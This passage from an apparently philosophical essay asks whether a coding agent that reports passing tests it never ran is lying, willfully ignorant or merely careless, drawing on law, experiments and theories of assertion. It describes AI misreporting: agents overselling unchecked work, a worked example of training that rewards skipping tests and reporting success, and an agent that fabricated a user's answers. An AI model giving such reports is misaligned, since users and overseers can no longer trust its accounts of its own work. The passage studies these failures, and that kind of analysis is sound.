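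Lynch argues that willful ignorance requires a suspicion, not a stronger or weaker attitude. If Speer had believed the camps were places of mass murder, it would be odd to call him ignorant of the killing. If he had been confident they were not, he would have had nothing to avoid finding out. The suspicion must also have a proper basis. Burke would not be willfully ignorant if he feared the disease only because a fortune-teller had predicted health problems, even if he happened to have it. An agent that noticed its loop started from 1 would have a proper basis for suspecting a fault.

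The motive matters because people fail to find things out for many other reasons. If Burke were too depressed to care whether he was ill, he would not be avoiding the doctor. Lynch also contrasts willful ignorance with a doctor who harms a premature baby's eyesight because he hasn't read the latest issue of his medical journal. The doctor is to blame for his ignorance, but he never wanted to be ignorant. An agent that skips the tests to save time, or because nothing prompts it to run them, is more like this doctor than like Speer.

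#### The difference from self-deception

Lynch thinks willful ignorance is different from self-deception, although philosophers often treat it as a kind of self-deception. A self-deceiver typically has strong evidence for an unwelcome truth but explains it away, becoming more confident in a falsehood than the evidence allows. A willfully ignorant person has seen only evidence that the truth is possible, reasonably suspects it, and avoids any evidence that might confirm the suspicion. Willfully ignorant people can be fully aware that they are doing this, whereas people who become fully aware that they are deceiving themselves are no longer deceived. Because willful ignorance is always intentional, Lynch thinks it generally deserves more blame than self-deception.

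An agent would resemble a self-deceiver if it ran the test, saw 1 instead of 12, and convinced itself that the test was out of date. It would resemble Burke instead if it noticed the odd starting value and ended its turn without testing. The faulty line is conclusive evidence that the program fails, but an agent that hasn't traced the loop hasn't recognized that.

### Willful ignorance without suspicion

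Wieland (2017), in *Willful Ignorance*, holds that a person can be willfully ignorant of something without suspecting it. In one of his examples, a mother doesn't ask how her son, a drug dealer, can afford the expensive gifts he brings her. She could and should consider the possibility that he deals drugs, but she doesn't, because knowing it would be inconvenient. Wieland counts her as willfully ignorant even if she sincerely believes that her son is not a dealer.

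Wieland's main argument against Lynch concerns shoppers who buy products made in slavery-like conditions. Shoppers who care about working conditions are often suspicious of what they buy, and those who don't care usually aren't. If willful ignorance required suspicion, only the concerned shoppers could be guilty of it, although both groups could find out equally easily. He finds this hard to accept.

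The argument suggests that unconcerned shoppers deserve no less blame, but people in different states of mind can be equally to blame. Lynch's doctor is also to blame, although he suspected nothing. Wieland himself grants that ignorance without suspicion may not be intended, and says what matters is that no external barrier caused it.

Wieland requires that the person fail to look because the truth is inconvenient. Someone who ignores a call because they dislike phone calls isn't willfully ignorant of the unwelcome news the caller had. A person can be unaware that inconvenience is the cause, so Wieland's cases without suspicion are much the same as motivated inattention, and the dispute is largely about which cases should share a name. For the coding agent, Lynch's narrower use of "willful ignorance" is more helpful, because it distinguishes an agent that had some attitude to its program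 from one that had none.

### Why courts treat willful blindness as knowledge

Many crimes require the defendant to have acted knowingly, so courts have had to decide how to treat people who deliberately avoided finding out. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a leading American decision from the Ninth Circuit, the defendant had driven a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He testified that a stranger in a Tijuana bar had offered him $100 to drive the car across the border. Jewell's friend turned the offer down, but Jewell accepted. He checked the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, and found nothing. He noticed an empty space in the trunk but didn't investigate it.

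The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict Jewell even if he had not known about the drugs, as long as his ignorance came entirely from a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction mainly because it considered deliberate ignorance as culpable as knowledge, and because it argued that awareness of a high probability can count as knowledge, since people ordinarily say they "know" things they are not certain of. The judges were also concerned that drug couriers would otherwise use deliberate ignorance as a defense.

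The U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011) applied the idea to a patent dispute. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. It bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where products usually carry no American patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him that it had copied the design, and he failed to find SEB's patent. The Court set out two requirements for willful blindness:

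- The defendant must believe that there is a high probability that the fact exists.
- The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

The Supreme Court distinguished willful ignorance from recklessness, which requires only knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, and from negligence, where a person should have known of the risk but did not. It rejected a lower court's ruling that "deliberate indifference" to a known risk was sufficient.

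By this standard, an agent that never calls the test runner is probably at most reckless. The case for willful blindness would be stronger if the agent believed that a particular test would fail and wrote a test command that left it out. The Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, also requires deliberate avoidance. Jurors may not find that the defendant knew a fact if the defendant actually believed it was untrue, or was only negligent, careless or foolish. But prosecutors don't have to show that the defendant's motive for avoiding the truth was to have a defense later.

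#### What critics object to

Anthony Kennedy dissented in both cases, first as an appeals judge and 35 years later as a Supreme Court justice. In Jewell's case, he objected that the jury instruction didn't mention a high probability that drugs were present. He gave the example of a child in Mexico whose mother hands him a wrapped package, and who decides to take it home without learning what is inside. The child is innocent unless he is aware that it probably contains drugs. In the patent case, Kennedy argued that willful blindness is not knowledge, and that judges shouldn't treat it as knowledge even if the two are equally bad.

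Kennedy also doubted that willful ignorance and knowing wrongdoing are equally bad. He considered whether a lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying on the witness stand is as culpable as one who knowingly arranges the lie, and thought the answer might depend on the lawyer's reasons. He cited work by the legal scholars David Luban and Deborah Hellman. The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch holds that some willfully ignorant people are as culpable as those who know, while others are less culpable.

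These disputes are mostly about punishment. The courts' argument from equal culpability is an argument for treating someone as though they had known, so it can't show that an agent believed its program would fail. The argument about ordinary language is relevant to belief. If an agent was aware that its program would very probably fail, many people would say that it believed this, or even knew it.

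### Experiments on choosing not to know

People often decline to learn something relevant even when they could find out for free. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) showed this with a choice between two ways to divide money between the participant and a stranger. In the basic version, option A gave the participant $6 and the stranger $1, while option B gave each $5. According to *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, 74 percent of participants chose B, giving up $1 so that the stranger would get $4 more.

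In another version, participants still saw that A would pay them $6 and B would pay them $5, but not what the stranger would get. There were two possibilities:

| Option | Participant gets | Stranger gets, if interests conflict | Stranger gets, if interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

Participants could click a button to find out which was the case. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, report that 44 percent chose without clicking it. Participants also chose selfishly more often than when they could not avoid the information. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the findings in a double-blind experiment designed to rule out other explanations. Grossman and Hua combined 14 studies, in which 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45 percent) stayed ignorant. The rate in individual studies ranged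 from 16 to 73 percent.

Some of these participants were probably willfully ignorant in Lynch's sense. They knew that A might hurt the stranger, and not looking gave them an excuse to take the extra dollar. A chance of about one in two would be enough for suspicion, but it would hardly meet the courts' standard of high probability.

But others may not have paid attention. In one study that Grossman and Hua describe, ignorance was much more common when it was the default than when people had to choose whether to look, and it was rarest when the information appeared by default. Grossman and Hua think inattention, limited memory and shortsighted reasoning may explain a sizable share of the ignorance. But participants readily overrode the defaults when ignorance no longer gave them an excuse to be selfish, so defaults don't explain all of it.

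A coding agent is usually ignorant of test results by default, because it sees them only if it asks for a run or the harness runs the tests automatically. Not running the tests is therefore weaker evidence of avoidance than an active refusal would be.

#### Why people blame the willfully ignorant

Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2025), in *A framework for blaming willful ignorance*, review studies of how people judge such behavior. People blame the willfully ignorant less than those who knowingly cause harm, but more than those who were ignorant by accident. Ordinary judgments therefore don't fully support the courts' view that willful ignorance and knowledge are equally culpable. Kirfel and colleagues suggest that people draw three kinds of conclusion from someone's choice not to know:

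- About knowledge: the person probably suspected something. Even children judge that someone who turns down easily available information must already know the answer.
- About what would have happened otherwise: the person would probably have done the same thing with the information. In one experiment, participants thought a chief executive who chose to stay ignorant of a product's harms was more likely to have launched it anyway.
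- About character: the person cares too little about others or about the duty to be informed.

Participants in the executive experiment cared less about whether the ignorance was deliberate once they learned what the person would have done if informed. People also blame someone less when the information was expensive to get.

Unless an agent chose not to run its tests, users can't reasonably infer that it knew they would fail, though they may be tempted to if the tests would have taken only a second. If the agent skips tests just as often when its programs work, skipping them is little evidence of what it suspected.

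### Motivated inattention

Investors check their accounts less often when the news is likely to be bad, which economists call the ostrich effect. *The Ostrich Effect* (Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi, 2009) found that Scandinavian and American investors looked at their portfolios more often in rising markets than in flat or falling ones. *Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2016) found that investors' account logins fell by 9.5 percent after market declines.

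An investor might notice that the market has fallen, suspect a loss and decide not to check their account. That would be willful ignorance, or close to it. But an investor could also develop a habit of checking less after a fall without ever deciding to, because checking an account is pleasant when it has grown but not when it has shrunk. Investors would log in less after a fall in either case, so we can't tell from logins alone how many of them decided not to look.

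The word "deliberate" is unclear in such cases. In *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance*, Kornhauser imagines a student who fills her timetable with psychology, economics and political science, and asks whether she has chosen to be ignorant of physics. He also asks whether a decision rule that disregards relevant facts counts as deliberate ignorance if the rule evolved or is otherwise adaptive and nobody intended to disregard them. The second question applies to language models because training can give them such rules.

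### How training could teach an agent not to look

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training makes the behavior that earned more reward more likely. Suppose a grader reads an agent's final report but never runs its code, and gives 1 point if the report says the program works and 0 if it says the program failed. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent's first version of a program passes its tests, and $r$ the chance that the agent can repair a failing program after seeing the failure.

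An agent that skips the tests and always reports success earns 1 point every time. One that runs the tests and reports honestly earns, on average,

$$p + (1-p)r.$$

Checking therefore costs the agent

$$1 - \big(p + (1-p)r\big) = (1-p)(1-r).$$

If 80 percent of first versions pass and the agent can repair half of the rest, an agent that checks scores 0.9 points on average, 0.1 less than one that doesn't. On harder tasks, where only 40 percent of first versions pass, checking lowers the average score by 0.3, to 0.7. So the training discourages checking most where the program is most likely to fail.

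It could even produce an ostrich effect. Suppose the grader raises the reward by 20 percent when a report of success quotes a real test run. Checking now earns 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 points on the easier tasks and 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 on the harder ones, while skipping still earns 1. The best policy is then to run the tests on easy tasks and skip them on hard ones.

An agent can follow this policy without suspecting that a particular program fails. It only has to respond to something that distinguishes hard tasks from easy ones, such as a long description. Probes have shown that models' hidden states carry information about difficulty. That information would amount to a suspicion if the agent also applied it to its own program, for example by expecting or planning for a failure. If the information only makes the agent less likely to run a test, it is hard to call it a view of the program.

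A grader that runs the code reverses the incentive. If the agent earns a point only when its final program passes, skipping the tests earns $p$ and checking still earns $p + (1-p)r$. Checking then adds 0.1 points on the easier tasks and 0.3 on the harder ones. Actual training is more complicated than either example and may combine automatic tests with judgments of the agent's writing. The calculation shows only that rewarding apparent success could teach an agent not to check its work, even if the agent has nothing to hide.

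The motive in such a case is also unlike a person's. An investor avoids looking because it would feel bad now. The agent had its incentive during training, and may now be acting out of habit in a session that offers no reward. It could also have learned to think about rewards and to avoid a test run because a failure would spoil its report. If it then suspected a failure and skipped the run for that reason, it would be willfully ignorant.

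### Obstacles missing from reports

An agent can also mislead a user by leaving something out. Suppose a missing file keeps an agent from finishing part of its task, and its report doesn't mention the file.

An omission like this can have several causes, all of which would produce the same report. The model may have known that the missing file mattered and concealed its absence to make the work look complete. Training may have rewarded smooth reports, so the model tends to leave out obstacles without deciding to hide them. The model may also have judged the obstacle too minor to mention, or lost track of it during a long session.

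If the developer then tells the agent to mention obstacles and such omissions become rarer, that would suggest the agent often had the information and could report it when told to. It wouldn't show whether the agent had been concealing the obstacles or overlooking them, because the instruction could reduce either.

Willful ignorance is a poor explanation for an agent's failure to report an obstacle it knows about. An agent that got an error when it tried to open a file already knows that the file is missing. It could still be willfully ignorant of the consequences, for instance if it suspected that its program would fail without the file and avoided running it. An agent that doesn't run its tests may never see an error, so if it doesn't report a fault, it may not have known about it.

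### What each explanation requires of the agent

The accounts differ in what they require of an agent whose program fails:

| Account | Must it suspect failure? | Must it decide not to look? | Can it believe the program passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willful ignorance (Lynch) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Willful blindness (U.S. courts) | Yes, as highly probable | Yes | No |
| Willful ignorance (Wieland) | No | No | Yes |
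| Motivated inattention | No | No, a decision rules it out | Yes |

Willful ignorance in Lynch's sense requires at least a suspicion, so nobody can consistently say that the agent had no view of its program and that it was willfully ignorant of the fault. If the agent wrote in its reasoning, "The loop may start in the wrong place, but a failing test would hold up the task, so I'll finish here," that would be good evidence of both the suspicion and the decision not to check. Without such a remark, the fact that it didn't run the tests isn't evidence of either.

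Failing to check is motivated inattention only if an incentive caused the failure, but the agent need not have suspected that anything was wrong. An agent might instead skip tests because its training data contains many sessions in which nobody ran them, or because it has learned that its programs usually work. To call the neglect motivated, we need some reason to think the agent would have checked more often if it had no incentive to avoid finding bad results.

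Both explanations apply to claims about what the program does. They are less plausible when the agent claims that it ran the tests, because an agent with a full record of its session has no need to investigate whether it did.

#### Is suspicion enough for a lie?

Suppose the agent suspects that its program fails, decides not to test it, and tells the user without qualification that the program passes. This is not a lie under the traditional definition if the agent only suspects the failure, but it is always a lie under the not-believed-true definition, because someone who is willfully ignorant in Lynch's sense believes neither that the program fails nor that it passes.

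Under Marsili's and Krauss's conditions, the answer depends on how strong the suspicion is. An agent that meets the courts' high-probability standard would normally satisfy both. It may also satisfy the traditional definition, if high confidence counts as belief.

The legal rule lets courts hold people responsible as if they had known. But under a definition of lying that requires belief, whether a report is a lie depends on what the speaker actually thought, so the rule doesn't make every such report a lie. Kennedy's objection to replacing one state of mind with another applies here too.

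A suspicious agent that leaves out its doubt, however, gives the user a false impression of its confidence. It could have avoided this by writing, "I haven't run the tests, and I'm not sure about the loop."

An agent that neglected to run the tests but never suspected a problem has no doubt to disclose. If it believes the program passes, saying so isn't a lie under any of these definitions, although the incentive may have shaped its belief. If it has no view, saying that the program passes is a lie only under the definition that counts asserting anything you don't believe to be true as lying.

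## Is it wrong to assert an unverified result even if it is not a lie?

An agent that sincerely believes its program works doesn't lie when it says so, and under most definitions of lying, neither does an agent that has no belief either way. A user who relied on either report could still complain that the agent shouldn't have said the program works when it didn't know. This complaint is based on the knowledge norm of assertion, the rule that one should assert only what one knows. A sincere speaker can break this rule by asserting something on poor grounds.

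### The case for the knowledge norm

Timothy Williamson introduced the modern version of the rule that one should assert only what one knows in *Knowing and asserting* (1996), where he compares the rules of assertion to the rules of a game. He thinks that asserting something without knowing it is like giving an order without the authority to give it. He offers three main arguments for the rule.

The first concerns how people challenge assertions. If an agent writes "all tests pass", the user can ask "How do you know?", although the agent said nothing about knowing. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* points out, a speaker can't properly answer by saying that they never claimed to know. "Do you know that?" is a sharper challenge, and "You don't know that!" rejects the speaker's authority. These challenges make sense if knowledge gives a speaker the right to assert.

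Williamson's second argument concerns sentences such as "All tests pass, but I don't know whether they do." The sentence could easily be true, yet it sounds absurd. Let $p$ be the claim that all tests pass, and let $Kp$ mean that the speaker knows it. Knowing a conjunction involves knowing both parts, and nobody can know something false, so

$$K(p \land \neg Kp) \;\Rightarrow\; Kp \land K\neg Kp \;\Rightarrow\; Kp \land \neg Kp.$$

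The last step is a contradiction. Nobody can know what the sentence says, so under the knowledge norm nobody can properly assert it.

The third argument is about lotteries. Suppose a lottery with 20 million tickets has held its draw but not yet announced the winner. A friend who tells you "Your ticket lost" is almost certainly right, but many people find the statement improper. "Your ticket almost certainly lost" would be fine. The friend knows only the odds, and plausibly, no one can know from the odds alone that a particular ticket lost.

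### Lottery tickets and untested code

An agent whose programs pass their tests 95 percent of the time is in a similar position if it has neither run nor traced its latest program. It can say that the program will probably pass. But if a one in 20 million chance of error is too high to assert "your ticket lost", a one in 20 chance is too high to assert "all tests pass".

Whether someone can assert a claim depends on more than the chance that it is wrong. DeRose (1996), in *Knowledge, assertion and lotteries*, considers someone who reads in the newspaper that the Bulls won last night's basketball game. This person can flatly say that they won, although a misprinted score is more likely than winning a large lottery. A natural explanation is that the printed score depends on the game, while the odds on a ticket are the same whether it won or lost.

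Running tests is like reading the score. Suppose one agent's programs pass 99.9 percent of the time and it never tests them. Another agent's programs pass only half the time, but it runs the tests, and its test runner gives the wrong result in one case out of 100. When the runner reports success, the chance that the program really passes is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.99}{0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.01} = 0.99.$$

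The first agent's reports of success are wrong 0.1 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for the second agent's. But the first agent would report success even if its program were broken, and the second almost certainly wouldn't. By analogy with DeRose's cases, only the second agent is entitled to say flatly that the tests pass. A user who just wants as few errors as possible could still reasonably prefer the first agent.

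The comparison with lotteries is flawed because a ticket holder has no evidence about their own ticket, whereas an agent has read and written its program. If the agent traces the program correctly, it may know the result without running it. The agent can also often get the result with one command, while the ticket holder has to wait for the announcement, so the agent's ignorance is harder to excuse.

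The lottery judgment is disputed. In *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, Benton defends the knowledge norm but gives lottery cases less weight than the other evidence, because even some supporters of the norm don't find such assertions clearly wrong. But the case against the agent doesn't depend on lottery cases, because a one in 20 chance of failure is large enough to matter to most users.

Saying that all the tests pass is riskier than saying that one of them does. In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) imagine a party to which 98 guests have said they will come. If each has a 99 percent chance of coming, independently of the others, the chance that all 98 come is $0.99^{98}$, or about 37 percent. The same is true of 98 independent tests that each have a 99 percent chance of passing. But tests of the same code often fail together, and without independence the chance that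 all 98 pass could be anywhere from 2 to 99 percent. An agent that is confident that each test passes may therefore have little reason to be confident that they all do.

### What if the report happens to be true?

Suppose the agent reported that its program passes without running or tracing it, and was right. Maitra and Weatherson, in *Assertion, Knowledge and Action*, say it is close to orthodoxy that a proper assertion needs more than truth, so someone who merely guessed shouldn't have spoken. But philosophers disagree about what else a speaker needs. The table shows whether each proposed rule allows an agent to say that the program passes if it believes so because of a 95 percent success rate, and if it has no view.

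| One should assert only what | Believes it, from a 95% record | Has no view |
|---|---|---|
| One knows | Wrong | Wrong |
| Is true | Permitted | Permitted |
| One believes | Permitted | Wrong |
| It is reasonable to believe | Depends on whether 95% is enough | Depends on whether 95% is enough |
| One believes with good reason | Depends on whether 95% is enough | Wrong |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* illustrates an awkward consequence of the truth rule with a man who tells a friend that he has a cat at home, unaware that thieves have just taken it. By the rule, he should have said that he has no cat, although he had every reason to think he did. Defenders of the rule distinguish following it from having reason to think one is following it, so an agent that guesses right follows the rule but deserves no credit.

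Jennifer Lackey's version of the fourth rule doesn't require belief. Her example is Stella, a teacher who believes in creationism but recognizes that the evidence supports evolution, and teaches her pupils that humans evolved from earlier species. Lackey thinks Stella's statement is proper because it would be reasonable to believe it. By the same rule, an agent with no view could properly report success if its record made success reasonable to believe.

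How much justification a speaker needs may depend on the stakes. Someone who vaguely remembers making a curry without cheese can say "There's no cheese in this" to a guest who dislikes cheese, but not to one with a deadly allergy. A 95 percent success rate might be enough for a script that renames holiday photos, but not for software that controls an insulin pump.

#### The view that assertion is weak

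Mandelkern and Dorst think people may assert whatever they believe, and that believing something takes very little confidence. In one of their examples, Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery, and 1,500 coworkers hold one each. If someone asks who will win, it is fine to answer "It'll be Claire", even though her chance is one in four.

They also dispute Williamson's first two arguments. Suppose a quiz contestant says she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War started, and the host tells her to guess. She can then properly answer "The war started in 1760", and it would be silly to ask how she knows. She still can't say "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did." Each half is acceptable alone, so a rule against asserting what one doesn't know can't explain why the combination is odd.

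This is a good objection to a knowledge norm that covers every assertion, but it does little to excuse the coding agent. Mandelkern and Dorst accept that standards vary with the context and that a witness under oath shouldn't just say what she thinks. A test report is more like testimony than a quiz answer, because the user wants to know what happened and the agent could normally find out. On Mandelkern and Dorst's view, the agent may answer "It'll pass" if a user asks "Do you think this will pass?", but nobody asked it to guess in its final report.

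#### The view that there is no special rule

In *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion*, Greenberg thinks that the general rule against acting on poorly supported beliefs already explains what is wrong with asserting something on weak grounds. In 2017 the British prime minister Theresa May called an early election to increase her majority, but lost her majority instead. One can criticize her for acting without enough evidence that she would gain seats, and the criticism doesn't require a special rule about elections. A sincere assertion is also an action, so the same criticism applies to an agent that reports success because it believes, on weak grounds, that its program works.

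Greenberg's rule applies less well to an agent with no view, because that agent isn't acting on a belief about its program. Peter Pagin's alternative covers this case better. He suggests that people who assert something represent themselves as knowing it, and that misleading people is wrong. Greenberg objects that this makes the fault moral, when Williamson was trying to explain a fault in the speaker's grounds. That distinction probably matters little to a user who has relied on the report.

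### Can an AI system assert anything?

These rules apply only to assertions, and a sentence on a screen isn't always an assertion. An agent that can't assert can't break the knowledge norm. It also can't lie under definitions that treat lying as a kind of assertion, such as Simpson's.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for a system to make assertions. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they are there to be true or informative, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. Models further trained for correctness may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn think they still fail the second.

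A coding agent's reports may not meet even the first requirement. If training rewards reports that please a grader, whether or not they are true, it is doubtful that their function is to describe the program.

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain that sanction, as Butlin and Viebahn use the term, requires that others keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker be sensitive to this, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. Users can track how often an agent's reports are right, and training can make a model respond to such judgments, so the obstacle is the third condition. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It meets the first two conditions, but it has no interests that a loss of credibility could harm. They see little reason to think that current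 chatbots have such interests either, since having them would probably require being conscious or caring about something.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also concludes that current models can't assert, but by an argument about respect. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A cooperative speaker has "discursive respect" for the hearer. This is a disposition to give proper weight to what the hearer wants from the conversation when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly.
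2. In a joint activity, people owe respect to anyone who has respect for them. Otherwise they are taking advantage of the other's efforts.
3. People don't owe current models this respect, so the models don't have it and aren't cooperative speakers.
4. Assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge as people do when they successfully give their word, and this requires the ability to cooperate.
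5. Current models therefore can't assert.

One might reply that it shouldn't matter whether we call a computer's announcement at an airport an assertion, since it informs passengers just as well as an employee's. Almotahari answers that if the announcement doesn't depend on cooperation, it passes on knowledge in a different way, perhaps as a reliable clock does.

The second step seems the most doubtful. An agent might reliably take account of what its user needs to know, but it isn't clear that this alone means the user owes the agent anything. Someone who denies that it does can accept that people owe models nothing and still think models are cooperative speakers.

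Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) that models lack the intentions that would give their words literal meaning. If they are right, "all tests pass" would be neither true nor false as the agent's own statement. Cappelen and Dever, by contrast, suggest in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) that theorists could abstract from the human case to develop a notion of assertion that fits AI systems.

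Williams and Bayne prefer a middle position. They think chatbots, like toddlers, are capable of what they call proto-assertion. A toddler who answers "Zoo!" when someone asks what she did today is not yet fully asserting that she went to the zoo. Adults correct toddlers who call a rhinoceros a dinosaur, but don't treat them as fully responsible speakers. Users could hold agents to the knowledge norm in the same way.

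### Who answers for the report?

If the agent doesn't assert its report, perhaps someone else asserts it through the agent. Williams and Bayne discuss an example from the philosopher Philip Nickel, in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to a store to buy flour. She makes the request, but he is responsible for it. Nickel thinks responsibility for machine-generated speech likewise lies with people or companies, or with nobody.

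In the father's case it is clear who is speaking through whom, and it is fairly clear when a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and stands behind every fine. But nobody at the company that built a coding agent has seen a particular user's program or decided to say that its tests pass. The company might be responsible for the agent's report if it had told users they could rely on such reports. Otherwise, it is hard to say that the company asserted anything.

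A user who repeats an agent's unverified result also asserts it. Suppose a developer copies the agent's "all tests pass" into a message asking colleagues to accept the new code. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a forum post, argues that someone who publicly asserts a claim should stake some reputation on it. The developer does this, and colleagues can ask "How do you know?" "The agent said so" is a good answer if the agent's reports depend on actual test results, as a newspaper's scores depend on the games. If the agent reports success regardless of the results, the developer knows no more than someone who guesses from how often such tests pass.

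Even if the report is nobody's assertion, users can still fault it as they would a fuel gauge that always shows a full tank. The gauge is defective, and its maker may be to blame, though no norm of assertion has been broken.

### How wording changes the commitment

Compare three sentences that an agent might write about a program it hasn't run:

- "All tests pass."
- "This should pass."
- "I have not run the tests."

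An agent that says "All tests pass" commits itself to the result without qualification. If it has only its success rate to go on, it can't defend the sentence as short for "I think all tests pass". Mandelkern and Dorst think assertion is weak, but they argue that plain statements don't contain a hidden "I think". "I think Joe will win, but I don't know" is fine, while "Joe will win, but I don't know" is odd even as an answer to "Who do you think will win?"

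"This should pass" makes a weaker claim. Benton observes that speakers can naturally add "but I don't know" to hedged statements. For example, "This should pass, but I don't know whether it does" sounds fine. "Perhaps the tests pass; indeed, I know they do" sounds strange, because a speaker who knows has no reason to hedge. A hedge therefore suggests to the user that the agent doesn't know the result.

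A hedged statement can still break the knowledge norm. "This should pass" means there is reason to expect success, and an agent that can see neither its program nor its own record doesn't know that there is. The models that Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated their chances of success, so even a hedged claim can be too strong. A hedge also loses its value if the agent adds it to every report, even reports of tests it ran.

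"I have not run the tests" is an assertion about the session, and an agent with a complete record of the session can know it. It satisfies all the rules in the table. It also corrects the impression that a run took place, but the user still doesn't learn whether the program is likely to work. A better report would also give the agent's grounds: "I haven't run the tests. I traced the example [5, 8, 7, 1] by hand and got 12." The user can then decide how much to rely on the trace.

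### Carelessness and deceit

We can tell that a report breaks the knowledge norm without settling what the agent believed. Nobody can know something false, so every false report breaks the norm, whether it was a lie, an honest error or a confabulation. A true report also breaks it if the agent had no grounds for it, or none beyond its general success rate. This makes the norm a natural starting point for grading reports by the evidence behind them.

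Judging a true report can still require knowing something about what happened inside the model, because the network may have worked out the result of a short program without writing anything down. The agent might then have known that its program passes the tests, but that wouldn't justify claiming to have run them.

Greenberg also argues that the knowledge norm misdescribes what is wrong with lying. "You shouldn't have said that if you didn't know it" is a strange criticism of a liar, whose fault is deception rather than a lack of evidence. The norm by itself doesn't distinguish an agent that deceived its user by reporting success after seeing a test fail from one that carelessly trusted its usual success rate and didn't check, because both broke the same rule.

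The norm also doesn't settle how much blame a speaker deserves. Suppose an agent runs the tests, sees them pass and says so, but another program has changed a file in the meantime and one test now fails. The report is false, so it breaks the norm, yet the agent did nothing unreasonable. Williamson would say that the agent has an excuse. Critics reply that the norm should allow any statement the speaker has good reason to think true. On either view, the agent's defense is that it had good reason to believe its report, and an agent that never ran or examined its program can't offer that defense.

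## What measurements would tell these cases apart?

Comparing a report with the record of the session takes little effort and works on ordinary users' transcripts. Testing for belief usually requires an experiment in which researchers can stop, copy and restart the agent.

### Classifying reports without asking about belief

In 2026 the research organization Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from its own use of coding agents and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a growing public dataset of sessions by open-source developers. Claude Opus 5, a language model, used a written rubric to judge each transcript for overselling. An agent oversells when it leads the user to think that the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the transcript supports, whether or not it lied on purpose.

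Overselling counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into production. While developing the rubric, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol make the best case it could against each severe verdict, arguing that no overselling had occurred, and then decide whether the verdict should stand. Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8 percent of the SWE-chat sessions.

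That figure is more likely to be too low than too high, because the researchers worked mainly to avoid false alarms and told the judge to treat anything unknown as not severe. The judge also saw only the transcript, so it couldn't always tell how much a skipped test mattered. Different models had worked on different tasks for different users, so the study can't be used to rank them. Transluce decided not to measure laziness, because it is hard to prove from a transcript that an agent neglected something. Motivated inattention and willful ignorance are forms of neglect, so they are also hard to identify from a transcript.

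Yang and colleagues found a much higher rate in the same dataset, but that doesn't conflict with this, because they counted every unfaithful claim, even a miscounted to-do list.

The two teams treat a missing test differently. Under Transluce's rubric, the claim that tests pass is unsupported if the transcript contains no test run. Yang and colleagues say that a missing test does not by itself make a claim unfaithful. Suppose an agent wrote the correct version of `solution`, ran nothing and said "The function works." Transluce's judge could call this overselling because the agent never tried the function, while an annotator following Yang and colleagues could accept the claim because the code supports it. Transluce's rule measures whether the agent checked its work, and Yang and colleagues' rule comes closer to measuring whether the agent was right.

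#### Mistake or fabrication?

Transluce's rubric doesn't count honest mistakes as severe, but a claim qualifies as an honest mistake only if the agent had something to misinterpret, such as a log line, a partial output or an exit code (the number a program returns to signal success or failure). If the transcript contains no source for a claim, the judge must treat it as fabrication, even if nothing shows what the agent believed.

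The rubric illustrates this with an agent that had to interview a user about a planned product. Its question tool was broken, and all sixteen questions came back with empty answers. The agent recorded specific choices as the user's decisions anyway. Nobody can misread an empty reply as a choice, so the judge should call this fabrication.

The result would be different for a case from Yang and colleagues, in which an agent ran a code checker but kept only the line of output showing that 236 files had been checked and no fixes applied. The agent reported "All clean." The line it kept doesn't rule out errors, and a later check found one. But the agent's claim could be a mistake, because it had real output that it could have misread.

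If an agent says "I ran the tests and they all pass" but the session contains no test run, its report can contain both a fabrication and a mistake. The claim that it ran the tests is a fabrication because it has no source. The claim that they pass does have a source, because the agent wrote the program, and may be a mistake if the agent misread its own loop.

Two people can apply the rule to the same transcript and compare their verdicts. It also removes the weak defense that nothing in the transcript proves the agent knew better. But it can't separate lies from confabulation or indifference. The hospital patient who described a day at his old job would count as fabricating, though he believed his story. "Mistake" also covers different cases, because a source in the transcript may have played no part in the claim. An agent that misread its loop and an agent that never looked at it again can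 leave identical transcripts.

*AgentSWE* offers a small clue about why agents make such claims. All nine final reports that the records contradicted said the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. If agents were simply bad at remembering their sessions, some should have claimed too little. The errors therefore probably weren't random, but deliberate lying, a habit of reporting success and an assumption that tasks end well would all lead agents to claim too much.

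### What each account predicts

The accounts differ more clearly in their predictions about the agent before and after its report. The table lists predictions that follow from applying the definitions to a faulty program. "Indifference" stands for an agent whose report doesn't depend on whether it is true.

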